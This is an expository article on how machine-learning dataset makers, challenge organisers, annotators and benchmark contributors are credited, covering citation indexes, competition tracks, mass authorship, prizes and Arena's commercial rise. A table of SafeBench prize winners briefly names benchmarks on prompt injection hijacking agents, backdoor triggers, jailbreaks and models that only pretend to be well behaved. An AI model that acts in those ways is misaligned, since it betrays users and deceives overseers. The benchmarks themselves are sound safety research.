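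McCullum and colleagues proposed a different measure, a version of the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. A dataset's h-index is calculated the same way, using the papers that cite it. MIMIC scored 166 and UK Biobank 211. This measure rewards datasets that lead to influential work, and large numbers of rarely cited papers can't inflate it. However, it still relies on people citing the dataset, and it favours older datasets, since both the papers that use them and the citations to those papers take years to accumulate.

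### Data inside language models

Large language models create a new way to use data without credit. Their developers train them on enormous collections of text and other data, and readers usually can't tell which datasets influenced a model's answer. Silvello writes that these datasets are "in practice, lost to citation". Researchers already study whether a model's answers cite documents that support them, but mainly so that readers can check the answers. Hardly anyone has worked on the separate problem of crediting the people who made the data.

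One approach is to estimate how much each dataset contributed to a model. Data Shapley, which Silvello mentions, does this using a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly without datasets A and B, 70% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 75% with both. Adding A improves the score by 20 points if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 17.5 points. B's share is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.5. The two shares add up to the full gain of 25 points.

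The exact calculation requires a trained model for every combination of datasets. With 30 datasets there are more than a billion combinations, so researchers have to use approximations, which Silvello says still require a lot of computation. They would also need to know what went into the training data, so he considers the approach realistic only for open models with documented data. Even then, the result would be a list of percentages, and there is no agreed way to turn these into something a citation index could count.

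Silvello would start with systems that look things up before they answer. When a model consults a database, the system can record which database it used and the search it ran, so it could print a proper reference. The reference would still need to be specific. If a model retrieves the fact that aspirin treats headaches from Wikidata, a public database of facts, writing "according to Wikidata" would not distinguish that fact from millions of others or credit the person who entered it or the study it came from.

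Silvello also suspects that the problem will reinforce itself. Models learn to write from existing papers, which contain far fewer proper references to data than to other papers, so they may cite data even less carefully than people do. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking models to write about experiments that used well-known datasets and then checking the references.

### The growing share of dataset papers

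Researchers have kept making more datasets despite these losses. Pramanick and colleagues found that the share of NLP papers with a new dataset had risen steadily since the 1990s, and faster since the late 2010s. They suggest that newer language models do so well on the standard tests that researchers have to collect more data to evaluate them. The language model they used probably overestimated the share in every year, but the trend could still be right if it didn't overestimate recent years more than earlier ones.

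Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures in *QUITOBENCH* by searching titles. They counted papers posted from 2020 to 2025 on arXiv, a website whose papers may not have been peer reviewed. They treated a paper as introducing a benchmark or dataset if its title contained a phrase such as "benchmark", "a dataset" or "new corpus".

| Field | Share of papers, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| NLP | 9.9% |
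| Speech and audio | 7.0% |
| Computer vision | 6.8% |
| Time series (such as sales or web traffic over time) | 4.2% |

Xue and colleagues were introducing a benchmark for time series, so they had an interest in finding a shortage in that field. Their search would have missed the 2009 ImageNet paper, which they gave as an example of a title that makes its purpose clear, because that title calls ImageNet a "database". The search would also have counted a method paper whose title began with "Introducing". The figures are more useful for comparing fields than for estimating the number of dataset papers.

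The growth has continued into 2026, at least at ICLR, where the share of submissions on datasets and benchmarks more than doubled in two years.

Neuromorphic research has produced more datasets, which could have meant fewer citations for each, but the number of papers that use them has grown as well. For every new dataset in a given year, about 14 papers cited an existing one, and this ratio stayed fairly steady for a decade. However, the citations have become a little less evenly spread over time, so someone who releases a new dataset can't count on 14 citations.

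## 2023 to 2026: proposals to credit the people who run challenges

People who run challenges spend much of their time on rules, scoring software and entrants' questions. Nobody cites this work, whereas dataset makers can at least hope for citations to their data. To make the work easier to plan and publish, a group of experienced organisers, Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues (2025), gathered their advice in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a book whose editors include Isabelle Guyon.

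### What running a challenge involves

Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, compare organising a challenge to launching a product. In their account and the book's other chapters, the main steps are:

1. Choose one main question and, if possible, a single score. Forcing several goals into one number can favour one of them by accident.
2. Prepare data that entrants haven't seen, and check them for leakage, meaning accidental clues to the answers.
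3. Run baselines, from crude methods to the state of the art. A large gap between them shows that the task is neither trivial nor hopeless.
4. Hold a pilot. Volunteers look for flaws in the data and rules, and then can't enter the challenge themselves.
5. Open the challenge with a public leaderboard and a limit on submissions, since entrants can learn the test answers by trial and error. Score the final entries on fresh hidden data.
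6. Check the winners' code, look for cheating and award the prizes.
7. Analyse the results. Entrants describe their methods on a fact sheet, ideally before they see the final ranking, because losers have little reason to do it afterwards.

The hidden test set has to be large enough to distinguish between good entrants. For classification, Escalante and colleagues suggest at least 100/E examples, where E is the winner's expected error rate. If that rate is 1%, the test set needs at least 10,000 examples. The winner would then make about 100 mistakes, and chance would typically shift that number by about 10 (the square root of 100), so the organisers would measure an error rate of 1%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. Entrants with error rates of 1.00% and 1.05% would be practically tied.

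Albrecht and colleagues estimate the work at 960 hours, or six months for one person working 160 hours a month. The table groups their 16 tasks and adds the publication each can lead to.

| Work | Hours | Possible publication |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and formatting data | 150 | Dataset paper |
| Setting the metric, formats and rules | 150 | Paper on the challenge's design |
| Baselines and starter software | 100 | Software paper, or part of a report |
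| Website and guidelines | 75 | None |
| Testing | 25 | None |
| Running the challenge | 100 | None |
| Preparing workshops | 50 | None |
| Analysing results and writing reports | 150 | Report on the challenge |
| Putting results online | 50 | None |
| Editing workshop proceedings | 100 | Edited volume |
| Distributing prizes | 10 | None |

About a third of the hours go to tasks that lead to no publication of their own. At the assumed two hours a week, the figure for running the challenge covers nearly a year, although many challenges last only a few months.

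The total can also be far too low. Learning to Run a Power Network, a 2020 NeurIPS competition on controlling an electricity grid, lasted four months, had 300 participants and cost about €390,000: €170,000 for design and scientific expertise, €120,000 for engineering, €70,000 for data, and €30,000 for prizes, travel and events. Several people spent more than a year building the simulation software that the competition series needed. By contrast, a week-long winter school in the French Alps, where about 50 people worked on a health data challenge, cost €30,000 in 2024, including accommodation and meals.

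Entrants usually do much more work than organisers. In the book's example, 150 entrants work 100 hours each, or 15,000 hours, nearly 16 times the estimate for the organisers. Most entrants win nothing, so they have a claim to credit too.

### Who signs the papers

A challenge can produce several kinds of paper, and the organisers have to decide early who will be named as authors. *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes most of the options in the table.

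| Form of credit | Whose names appear | Who is usually left out |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed proposal | Organisers | Entrants and later helpers |
| Organisers' report | Organisers | Entrants, even if the report describes their methods |
| Joint report | Organisers and the best or most original entrants | Other entrants |
| Winners' own papers | The winning teams | Organisers, who may get a citation |
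| Special issue or proceedings | Entrants as authors, organisers as editors | Entrants who don't write a paper |
| Benchmark that stays open | Later entrants, on the leaderboard | People who maintain it |

None of these forms reliably credits labellers, testers or the platform's staff.

Organisers can sometimes earn separate credit for the data. Escalante and colleagues reprint a successful proposal for a NeurIPS 2022 challenge on learning from a handful of images. The proposal names six organisers, with the two leaders first and the rest in alphabetical order. Several of them also co-authored the collection of 30 datasets that the challenge used.

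Organisers can reward entrants by making them co-authors of a joint report. Albrecht and colleagues call co-authorship the most popular incentive among academics, although Escalante and colleagues cite an analysis of Kaggle in which prizes did the most to increase participation. The resulting author lists can be long. The main report on TrackML, a 2018 contest on reconstructing particle paths, lists 27 organisers and entrants as authors. A hiring committee can't tell from such a list who designed the scoring and who built a winning program. Organisers may also be reluctant to criticise a winning method when its inventor is a co-author.

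Separate papers make it clearer who did what, but organisers then depend on the winners to write them. *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a NeurIPS competition on fusion reactors, combines the two approaches. Its organisers plan to write a report and encourage the winning teams to publish their methods elsewhere.

IJCNN's *Call for Competition Proposals*, for a 2025 conference on neural networks, bars organisers and their PhD students from entering their own competition. This is a sensible guard against cheating, but students who help organise a challenge then have no chance of winning it, which makes authorship of the report more important to them.

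Marot and colleagues recommend turning a finished challenge into a benchmark that stays open, so researchers can keep submitting methods, share their code and compare results on several scores instead of one. They also advise organisers who apply for funding to allow at least a year for work after the challenge ends.

### The Higgs boson challenge

A challenge about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, shows how unevenly credit can be shared. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes the challenge, which David Rousseau helped organise. Physicists wanted to know whether recent machine-learning methods could pick out signs of the particle among other collisions. They released 250,000 simulated collisions, with 30 measurements for each, and held back about 550,000 more for scoring. The challenge ran on Kaggle for four months in 2014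 and had nearly 2,000 entrants, a record for the site at the time.

Gabor Melis won with a score of 3.81, an estimate of how many standard deviations above chance a discovery would be. Melis attributed the win more to careful testing than to an unusual model.

Tianqi Chen and Bing Xu finished 45th but received a special prize from the jury. Early in the competition they had released XGBoost, a program that combines many simple decision rules, and they helped other entrants use it. Many entrants used it, including some of the top ten. XGBoost became one of the main tools in Kaggle competitions, and the 2016 paper about it has tens of thousands of citations. Most of the citations come from people who weren't involved in the Higgs challenge, but many competitors learned about the program through the challenge.

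Another entrant, a physicist with the username kesterlester, worked out a substitute for a useful calculation whose software the organisers had not released. Sharing it significantly improved most participants' scores, but Kaggle's ranking gave no points for helping rivals.

Six organisers, including Rousseau and Guyon, wrote a 37-page report for the proceedings of a NeurIPS workshop. The report has far fewer citations than the XGBoost paper. The organisers released all the data through CERN, the European physics laboratory. Teachers and researchers have since used the data in courses, dissertations and papers.

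Some later papers misused the data. Each collision came with a weight that nearly reveals the answer, and some authors used it as an input despite a warning in the documentation. Others reported scores well above 3.81, which Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin attributed mostly to overfitting. The organisers could not check these scores on hidden data because they had released every answer.

### Fragile rankings and registered designs

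Entrants get much of their credit from the ranking, which can be unreliable. When researchers resampled the Higgs test data, Melis stayed first, but the second and third entrants could have swapped places. The team that led the public leaderboard had automatically submitted slightly altered entries five times a day, and it dropped several places on the hidden data.

*Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) offers statistical tests for whether the gaps between entrants are larger than chance would produce, and applies them to eight competitions. In the NeurIPS 2022 proposal that Escalante and colleagues reprint, however, the organisers planned to publish error bars but not to use them to declare ties. If two teams had the same rank, the one that submitted first would win.

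Challenges in medical imaging compare programs on tasks such as outlining tumours on scans. In *Why Rankings of Biomedical Image Analysis Competitions Should Be Interpreted with Care*, Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) reviewed 150 challenges and found that an algorithm's rank often depended on the choice of test data, the ranking method and the experts who had marked the correct answers. Published reports also tended to omit details that readers needed to interpret or repeat the results.

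The ranking method can decide the winner of a challenge. In an invented example, program A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three scans, and program B scores 85, 85 and 80. B wins on average score, by 83.3 to 70. If the organisers instead rank the programs on each scan and average the ranks, A wins, because it comes first on two of the three scans. Either rule is defensible, but organisers who choose one after seeing the results can choose the winner.

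MICCAI, the main medical-imaging conference, responded with structured proposals. It had 38 challenge tasks in 2022, the most of any conference surveyed in *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023). Organisers fill in a detailed form about their data, labels, metrics and ranking method, and reviewers judge it before the challenge begins. MICCAI later began publishing the accepted designs online with permanent identifiers, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Organisers must justify any change to a design and register a new version.

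Registering a challenge's design gives the organisers a citable document in their own names before anyone knows the results, and in return they can't quietly change the scoring. A registered challenge can still have a small test set, though, and other researchers may cite only the final report or the winner.

### The NeurIPS competition track

NeurIPS also reviews challenges before they start. According to *NeurIPS Competitions* (Guyon and Viegas, 2022), Guyon launched the competition track in 2017 as general chair and later pushed for the Datasets and Benchmarks Track as a NeurIPS board member.

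Organisers submit an eight-page proposal under their own names. NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge proposals as infrastructure, "not as research papers". Reviewers look for data leakage, unclear ranking rules and ways to game the score. They also consider whether the rules are fair to groups with less computing power and whether the timetable leaves time for analysis afterwards. These criteria suit a challenge much better than a general review form with questions about originality.

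NeurIPS accepts few competitions. Escalante and Kruchinina counted 25 in 2022, NeurIPS (2025) accepted 18 and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16. Organisers of an accepted competition get a workshop at the conference, but their proposal does not count as a paper in the proceedings. They have to write a paper after the competition, and NeurIPS has changed its policy on where that paper should go.

- For the 2021 and 2022 competitions, organisers could publish in special volumes of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), an open-access series. Kiela, Ciccone and Caputo edited *NeurIPS 2021 Competitions and Demonstrations Track*, and Ciccone, Stolovitzky and Albrecht edited *NeurIPS 2022 Competition Track*.
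- In 2023 NeurIPS dropped the separate volume and required organisers to submit their analysis to the next year's Datasets and Benchmarks Track. Reviewers could see the original proposal, and organisers had to justify any departure from it.
- In 2024 NeurIPS kept the requirement, which NeurIPS (2024) said would improve rigour, transparency and reproducibility.
- In 2025 NeurIPS offered a choice between the dataset track, with no guarantee of acceptance, and a PMLR volume, with guaranteed acceptance after a light review. NeurIPS offered the same choice in 2026, when the dataset track became the Evaluations and Datasets Track.

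The 2023 rule resembled MICCAI's registration and van Miltenburg's proposal for reviewing dataset plans but, unlike van Miltenburg's proposal, did not guarantee publication. NeurIPS held organisers to their plans but could still reject the paper a year later.

Organisers can publish a paper in the main NeurIPS proceedings through the Evaluations and Datasets Track. NeurIPS said it had no special guidelines for papers from the 2024 and 2025 competitions and would hold them to the same standards as other submissions. In its 2026 call for papers, NeurIPS asked for competition analyses that yield "important new insights", so a paper on a well-run challenge could struggle if a familiar method won. Treating these papers like any others protects the track's reputation, but it makes the organisers' reward depend partly on what the entrants discovered.

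Two other rules could cause trouble for competition organisers. The first lets authors keep part of a dataset private, but the public part has to be their main contribution, which is a problem if the hidden test set is the most valuable thing the organisers made. One 2026 competition, for example, evaluates synthetic humanitarian surveys against unreleased United Nations data, so its organisers may do better to write about the results than the data. The second rule makes double-blind review the track's default, although a competition usually has a public website that names its organisers. Authors can ask for single-blind review if they can't make a dataset anonymous.

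The ordinary route is also slow. Proposals for the 2026 competitions were due on 15 May 2026. If the 2027 conference keeps the same calendar, organisers will submit their analysis in May 2027, hear the decision in September and present the paper in December, about 19 months after the proposal.

*The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge* chose PMLR, saying that light review and guaranteed acceptance suited a paper meant to synthesise and report results. It also promised to keep the leaderboard, data and baselines online for at least three years.

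A rough calculation shows why the guarantee is attractive. Suppose a challenge takes six months of work and its paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at the Evaluations and Datasets Track, about the dataset track's rate in 2024. The expected yield is 0.042 papers per month, the same as for the method paper in the earlier example of a student choosing between projects. Guaranteed publication in PMLR raises the yield to 0.17, four times as much. The guaranteed route is therefore better if employers value a PMLR report at more than a quarter of a paper in the main proceedings. Both figures exclude work on proposals that NeurIPS rejects.

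The Web Conference's *competition track* for 2025 also gave each accepted competition a paper of four to eight pages in the conference proceedings, covering the problem, data, evaluation criteria and outcome. Organisers could submit a deeper analysis later. For 2026, the conference's *Call for Competitions* invited organisers and winners to publish in the companion proceedings instead. In *Call for Competition Proposals*, a co-chair of the 2026 track posting as cecile829 (2025) extended the deadline by 12 days because the schedule was tight and few proposals had arrived. The promise of a paper evidently wasn't enough to attract many organisers at short notice.

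Several leading conferences, including ICML, ICLR and CVPR, had no official competition track when Escalante and Kruchinina surveyed the field. These conferences host challenges at workshops, which usually have no proceedings, so organisers have to find somewhere else to publish. The journal DMLR accepts challenge papers. In 2025 it published a 42-page roadmap for running challenges by Escalante and four other experienced organisers.

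## 2023 to 2026: authorship, prizes, careers and money

A paper usually credits a handful of people, but some benchmark organisers have made every contributor an author. BIG-bench, first posted online in 2022, listed all of its more than 400 contributors as authors, roughly two per task. Anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged it against ten criteria, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains. The organisers wanted a steady supply of new tasks because researchers tended to drop a benchmark once programs matched human scores.

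### A thousand authors

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used the same idea to build a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions on more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A question went through four steps:

1. The contributor wrote a question with one checkable answer, explained the solution, and gave their name and institution.
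2. Several leading language models tried to answer it, and the organisers turned it away if the models succeeded. They logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions survived.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private so that they could detect models that had merely learned the public ones.

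Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author, and those with more accepted questions came earlier in the author list. The prizes totalled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* name Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, as the sponsor, and bar its staff, its contractors and the organisers from winning.

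About one in five of the questions that the models answered incorrectly were included in the public set, and at most 4% won money. The prize fund averaged about $38 per question sent to reviewers, which is poor pay for an expert who spends a day on one. Authorship probably attracted many contributors more than the money did, but Phan and colleagues offered both together and didn't test which one mattered.

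Other projects require more work. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Its *Contributing* page offers two points for an accepted task and six for connecting someone else's dataset to the system, and contributors need six points to be considered for authorship. Engineering work also earns points, although software maintenance seldom leads to authorship elsewhere. The project's leaders make the final decision and may thank people with fewer points in the acknowledgements. ResearchClawBench's *Open Call for Contributions* offers an acknowledgement for one task and the title of core contributor for ten or more.

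People who join a project after its paper is published are harder to credit. NeurIPS, for example, doesn't let authors add names after acceptance. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, invites new contributors to join future papers about the tasks they added. This works when the additions are substantial enough for another paper, but someone who corrects 50 old tasks might still get no credit.

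### What is one name worth?

Suppose a benchmark paper has 1,000 authors and 1,000 citations. The value of each name depends on how the reader divides the credit.

| Rule | Citations credited to each author | Total credited |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full count | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Divide by the square root of the number of authors | about 32 | about 32,000 |
| Divide equally | 1 | 1,000 |

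Citation indexes use the first rule, so a person who wrote one question gets the same citation count from the paper as the people who ran the project. Kaggle's 2015 ranking applied the second rule to teams. CSRankings, a popular ranking of computer science departments, divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. This keeps the total credit for a paper from growing with the number of authors, but it is unfair to organisers who spent a year on the project.

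No formula can fix this without information about who did what. Phan and colleagues provide some of that information by listing the organisers, question writers, late contributors and auditors separately, and by marking four people as joint first authors. A hiring committee could tell an organiser from a question writer in a minute or two, but it would have to open the paper, because a citation index shows only the total number of citations.

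Being one of a thousand authors on a paper probably helps most when someone has few other ways into the field. A physics student who wants a job evaluating AI models can point to a benchmark that the interviewers already know. An established physicist gains much less. For someone hoping to become a professor of machine learning, such a contribution does not replace a first-author paper. Mass authorship gives many people a little credit, and it suits work that can be divided into a thousand small pieces.

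### Credit for annotators

People who label data get less credit than people who write exam questions, partly because dataset makers often say nothing about them. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer-vision datasets, 36.6% of which did not describe the annotators.

Zulueta-Coarasa, Jug and colleagues (2023), in *MIFA*, proposed a remedy for biology, where an annotator may be a trained scientist outlining cells in microscope images. Their guidelines came from a workshop of 45 people, including annotators, biologists and software developers. They recommended that a dataset's records include:

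- each annotator's name or ORCID iD, a permanent number that distinguishes researchers who share a name
- the method and rules the annotators used, and how confident they were
- the date of each version, what changed, and a link to the version before it

New versions should also credit the original annotators, so that users don't overlook them, as often happens with the original makers of Cora. The workshop wanted archives to award badges for exceptional work, and thought clear records would let employers count annotation when they assess researchers.

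ORCID would help a biology doctoral student who labels images for months and will later apply for research jobs, but it would do very little for most of the 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers who labelled ImageNet. Many had other careers, and some might not want their names attached to a public dataset. Fair pay and a published pay rate matter more to them than authorship.

Physicists have begun to make similar plans. *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about sharing measurements from ARPES, which uses light to knock electrons out of a material and records their energy and direction. The plan would give each dataset a permanent identifier, credit everyone involved (including whoever supplied the sample), and require a citation when somebody reuses an identifiable dataset. It also calls for a separate form of credit when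 somebody trains a model on the entire database, but does not specify it.

Shen and colleagues also suggest a reward other than credit. The database's software would automatically convert a laboratory's files and make them quick to search, even before the laboratory shared them. Researchers would then have a reason to organize their data whether or not hiring committees took it into account.

### Prizes and grants for benchmarks

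The Everingham Prize pays $3,000 for service to computer vision, often many years after the work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that co-organised Humanity's Last Exam, offered much more money, and much sooner after the work. In March 2024 it opened SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks that measure risks from AI, with $250,000 in prizes funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. According to its *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, benchmarks had to be newer than the competition, and entrants could submit a paper they had already written about their benchmark. They had to release their code and data unless the organisers agreed that doing so would be dangerous.

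Judges considered how clearly the benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily people could evaluate the measurements. A benchmark also had to separate safety from general ability, because otherwise a model could earn a better safety score just by being more capable. The main criteria did not include originality, which conference review forms do include. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced eight winners from nearly 100 entries.

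| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill, with 40 professional-level exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an AI agent |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text models also defeat models that read images |
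| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting models that only pretend to be well behaved |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find errors in biology laboratory instructions |

With about 100 entries, the expected prize was around $2,500 per entry. That wouldn't pay for the months of work a benchmark takes, so probably few teams started one for the money alone. The prize money could have persuaded people who were already planning a benchmark to choose a safety topic or release their data. Winning also helps with publicity. In *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Stanford Law School promoted its student's part in Cybench, much as Mila had promoted an Everingham Prize.

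Prizes for new benchmarks can't reward years of maintenance. Every SafeBench entry was less than a year old at the deadline, so the judges mostly had to predict which benchmarks would be useful. Cybench was easier to judge because Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had already used it.

Grants can pay for work before it is done. In February 2026 Snorkel AI, which sells data for AI development, launched a $3 million programme for open benchmarks with several partners, including Hugging Face. The first projects included a new version of OSWorld, a test of agents that use ordinary computer programs, according to Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026). Snorkel AI now promises $30 million and reports more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development, according to its *Open Benchmarks Grants* page. Part of the original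 $3 million was an estimated value, so some of the support may be services rather than cash.

Venture capital firms now provide funding too. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, a16z listed grants to three people behind SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and to Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests. Such grants can support maintenance, which conferences hardly reward. But donors choose the subjects, and nearly all the projects named here test the abilities or dangers of the newest models, so a team correcting old medical data would probably have to find funding elsewhere.

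### Hiring, rankings and a data-sharing index

For over a decade, employers have had official encouragement to count datasets when assessing researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, recommends that institutions consider datasets and software as well as papers. In the same year, the US National Science Foundation began letting grant applicants list datasets and software among their "products". Neither requires hiring committees to give datasets much weight, and committees rarely explain their votes.

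CSRankings counts papers that a department's staff publish at selected conferences, using a public bibliography that groups papers by proceedings. Since 2022, dataset-track papers have appeared in the same NeurIPS proceedings as algorithmic papers, so a ranking built this way should count them equally. The 174 dataset-track papers from 2021 are in a separate series and would probably be left out. Merging the two volumes may therefore have helped dataset makers in such rankings more than any declaration about research assessment. These rankings still don't count datasets or platforms released without a conference paper.

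Surveys suggest that lack of recognition is only part of the problem. Švábenský and colleagues report that almost 75% of respondents to the 2023 survey on recognition for sharing data said they had never received any support with publishing it. In an earlier survey of 7,719 researchers, the most common obstacles were organising the data (46%), dealing with licences (37%) and choosing a repository (33%). A university might get more data released by hiring someone to help with these tasks than by changing its promotion rules, but that help would not make the work count for more.

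Švábenský and colleagues also cite an estimate that sharing data raises citations by 25%. Sharing may not cause the whole increase, because careful researchers may be more likely both to share data and to write good papers.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, opened a competition to design a data-sharing index, or S-index, that would score individual researchers on how they share data. The h-index does something similar for papers, and committees use it because they can read it at a glance.

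Such an index is hard to design because each obvious measure rewards the wrong thing in some cases. Suppose one researcher releases a single well-documented dataset that 200 groups use, and another splits a similar dataset into ten parts that 20 groups use in total. Counting datasets would put the second researcher ahead by ten to one, even though the first has ten times as many users. Counting users is clearly better here, but it favours popular subjects and older data, and somebody has to find the users who cite nothing. An index for people also has to divide credit for each dataset among its makers, which requires the kind of records that MIFA recommends. Even a well-designed medical index would affect machine learning only if computer science departments chose to use it.

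### Chatbot Arena and Papers with Code

Two platforms widely known in machine learning had very different fates. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On the standard chess scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Because visitors keep asking new questions, developers can't simply train a model on the answers.

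Visitors got free access to the models in exchange for their votes, and the project earned nothing for its first two and a half years, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Two of its researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then turned it into a company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised them. It is now called Arena.

| Date | Arena's progress |
|---|---|
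| April 2025 | The founders incorporate |
| May 2025 | Investors put in $100 million, at a valuation of $600 million |
| September 2025 | Arena begins selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies |
| December 2025 | Sales reach a rate of $30 million a year |
| January 2026 | Investors add $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Sales reach a rate of $100 million a year |
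| October 2026 | Investors add $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

The sales figures come mostly from The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), which adds that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, noted that the January valuation was nearly triple May's. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes the latest round.

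At the June rate, Arena's customers paid more in a day than SafeBench gave its eight winners combined. On paper, the founders' shares are worth far more than academic credit for a benchmark could bring. The university may gain too, because Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) records that its investment arm, UC Investments, helped lead the January round. Visitors cast more than 10 million votes and got free answers in return.

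Papers with Code was a free site that collected benchmark results and linked papers to their software. It started in 2018, and Facebook, now Meta, took it over in 2019. In 2024, Longjohn and colleagues still counted it among the most widely used sources of datasets. Meta closed it in July 2025.

The closure removed a form of credit for dataset makers. A dataset's page had listed the papers that used the dataset, including papers that cited the wrong source, and its makers could show that page to an employer. Copies of the old records survive but are no longer updated, so researchers can't use them to study how newer datasets become popular.

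Arena became rich and Papers with Code closed for reasons other than their popularity. Arena had a large crowd of people judging new models, which wealthy companies wanted and couldn't easily assemble themselves. Papers with Code organised public information, and its benefits were spread over thousands of researchers who would each have paid very little. It depended on one company's willingness to cover the costs. Most academic platforms are in a similar position, including the UCI repository, which has relied on government grants and student labour.

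### Who can sell evaluations and data

Demand for training data is even larger than demand for evaluations. The Next Web reports that Handshake's annualised sales of AI training services rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion in April, and that Mercor, which also supplies human labelling, passed $1 billion. Angelopoulos said that Arena competes with such companies "for the same dollar". AI developers spend heavily on data work, which Sambasivan's interviewees described as unglamorous and badly rewarded.

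Most people who do data work can't collect much of that money. The companies that find and manage the workers take the revenue and pass on part of it as wages. Academics have to choose between releasing a dataset freely and selling it privately. Arena avoided this choice because it could give away the ranking and sell the detailed analysis, but someone with a fixed set of labelled images has nothing similar to hold back. Even a good commercial idea can fail. Yupp, Arena's only direct competitor, raised $33 million and closed in March 2026.

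The money also creates conflicts of interest. Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks, a problem TechCrunch raised in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena responds that it has "structural neutrality". Public voting limits how far Arena could favour a customer without falsifying results, and its business would suffer badly if developers stopped trusting the ranking.

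Private testing can make a ranking unfair even when every vote is genuine. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest rating. If chance typically shifts a rating by five points, the published rating will be almost eight points too high on average, an advantage that a rival testing only one version doesn't get. Arena could prevent this by publishing every result, or by making developers choose a version before they see its rating, but either rule would make its private tests less attractive to paying customers.

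Sponsors of free benchmarks also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI helped organise Humanity's Last Exam while selling data to developers whose models would be tested on it, and Snorkel AI funds public tests in a market where it sells data. a16z gives grants to benchmark makers and owns part of Arena. Such companies can profit from deciding what everyone measures. NIST's scorers didn't face that temptation, because the government paid them and they sold nothing to the entrants. These conflicts don't show that any of the sponsors' results are wrong.

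## 2024 to 2026: dataset papers are held to the main conference's bar

By 2024 the chairs of the Datasets and Benchmarks Track no longer needed to attract papers and turned to raising standards. Submissions rose 84%, from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024, then 10% to 1,995 in 2025. In its account of the 2025 review process, NeurIPS described two years of work to align the track's criteria and procedures with the main track's, partly to protect the reputation of the proceedings the two tracks share.

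Employers will value a NeurIPS dataset paper as much as a NeurIPS method paper only if people believe it was as hard to get accepted. The Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 32.6% of submissions in 2023 but 25.3% in 2024. It accepted about 460 papers in 2024, and would have accepted about 590 at the 2023 rate.

### Equal acceptance rates

The main track accepted 25.8% of its submissions in 2024, half a percentage point more than the dataset track. The similar rates are weak evidence that NeurIPS now treated the two kinds of paper equally, because chairs have a good deal of control over how many papers they accept. NeurIPS presented the matching rates as a step towards alignment, not as a finding about how reviewers behave.

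The acceptance rates also don't measure the quality of the submissions. In a hypothetical example, each track receives 1,000 papers and accepts 250. Independent experts would judge 400 of the dataset papers good enough, but only 200 of the main-track papers. The dataset track then has to reject at least 150 good papers, while the main track accepts at least 50 that aren't good enough. Swapping the experts' numbers would reverse the unfairness but leave both acceptance rates at 25%.

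Reviewers' scores are also inconclusive. Dataset papers averaged 4.25 in 2025, and the chairs thought scores in their track tended to be higher and closer together than in the main track. They suggested this was partly because a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way an algorithm or a proof can be. The other reason they suggested was that a dataset's value is subjective, since one for a small, neglected subject may be worth as much as one for a famous problem.

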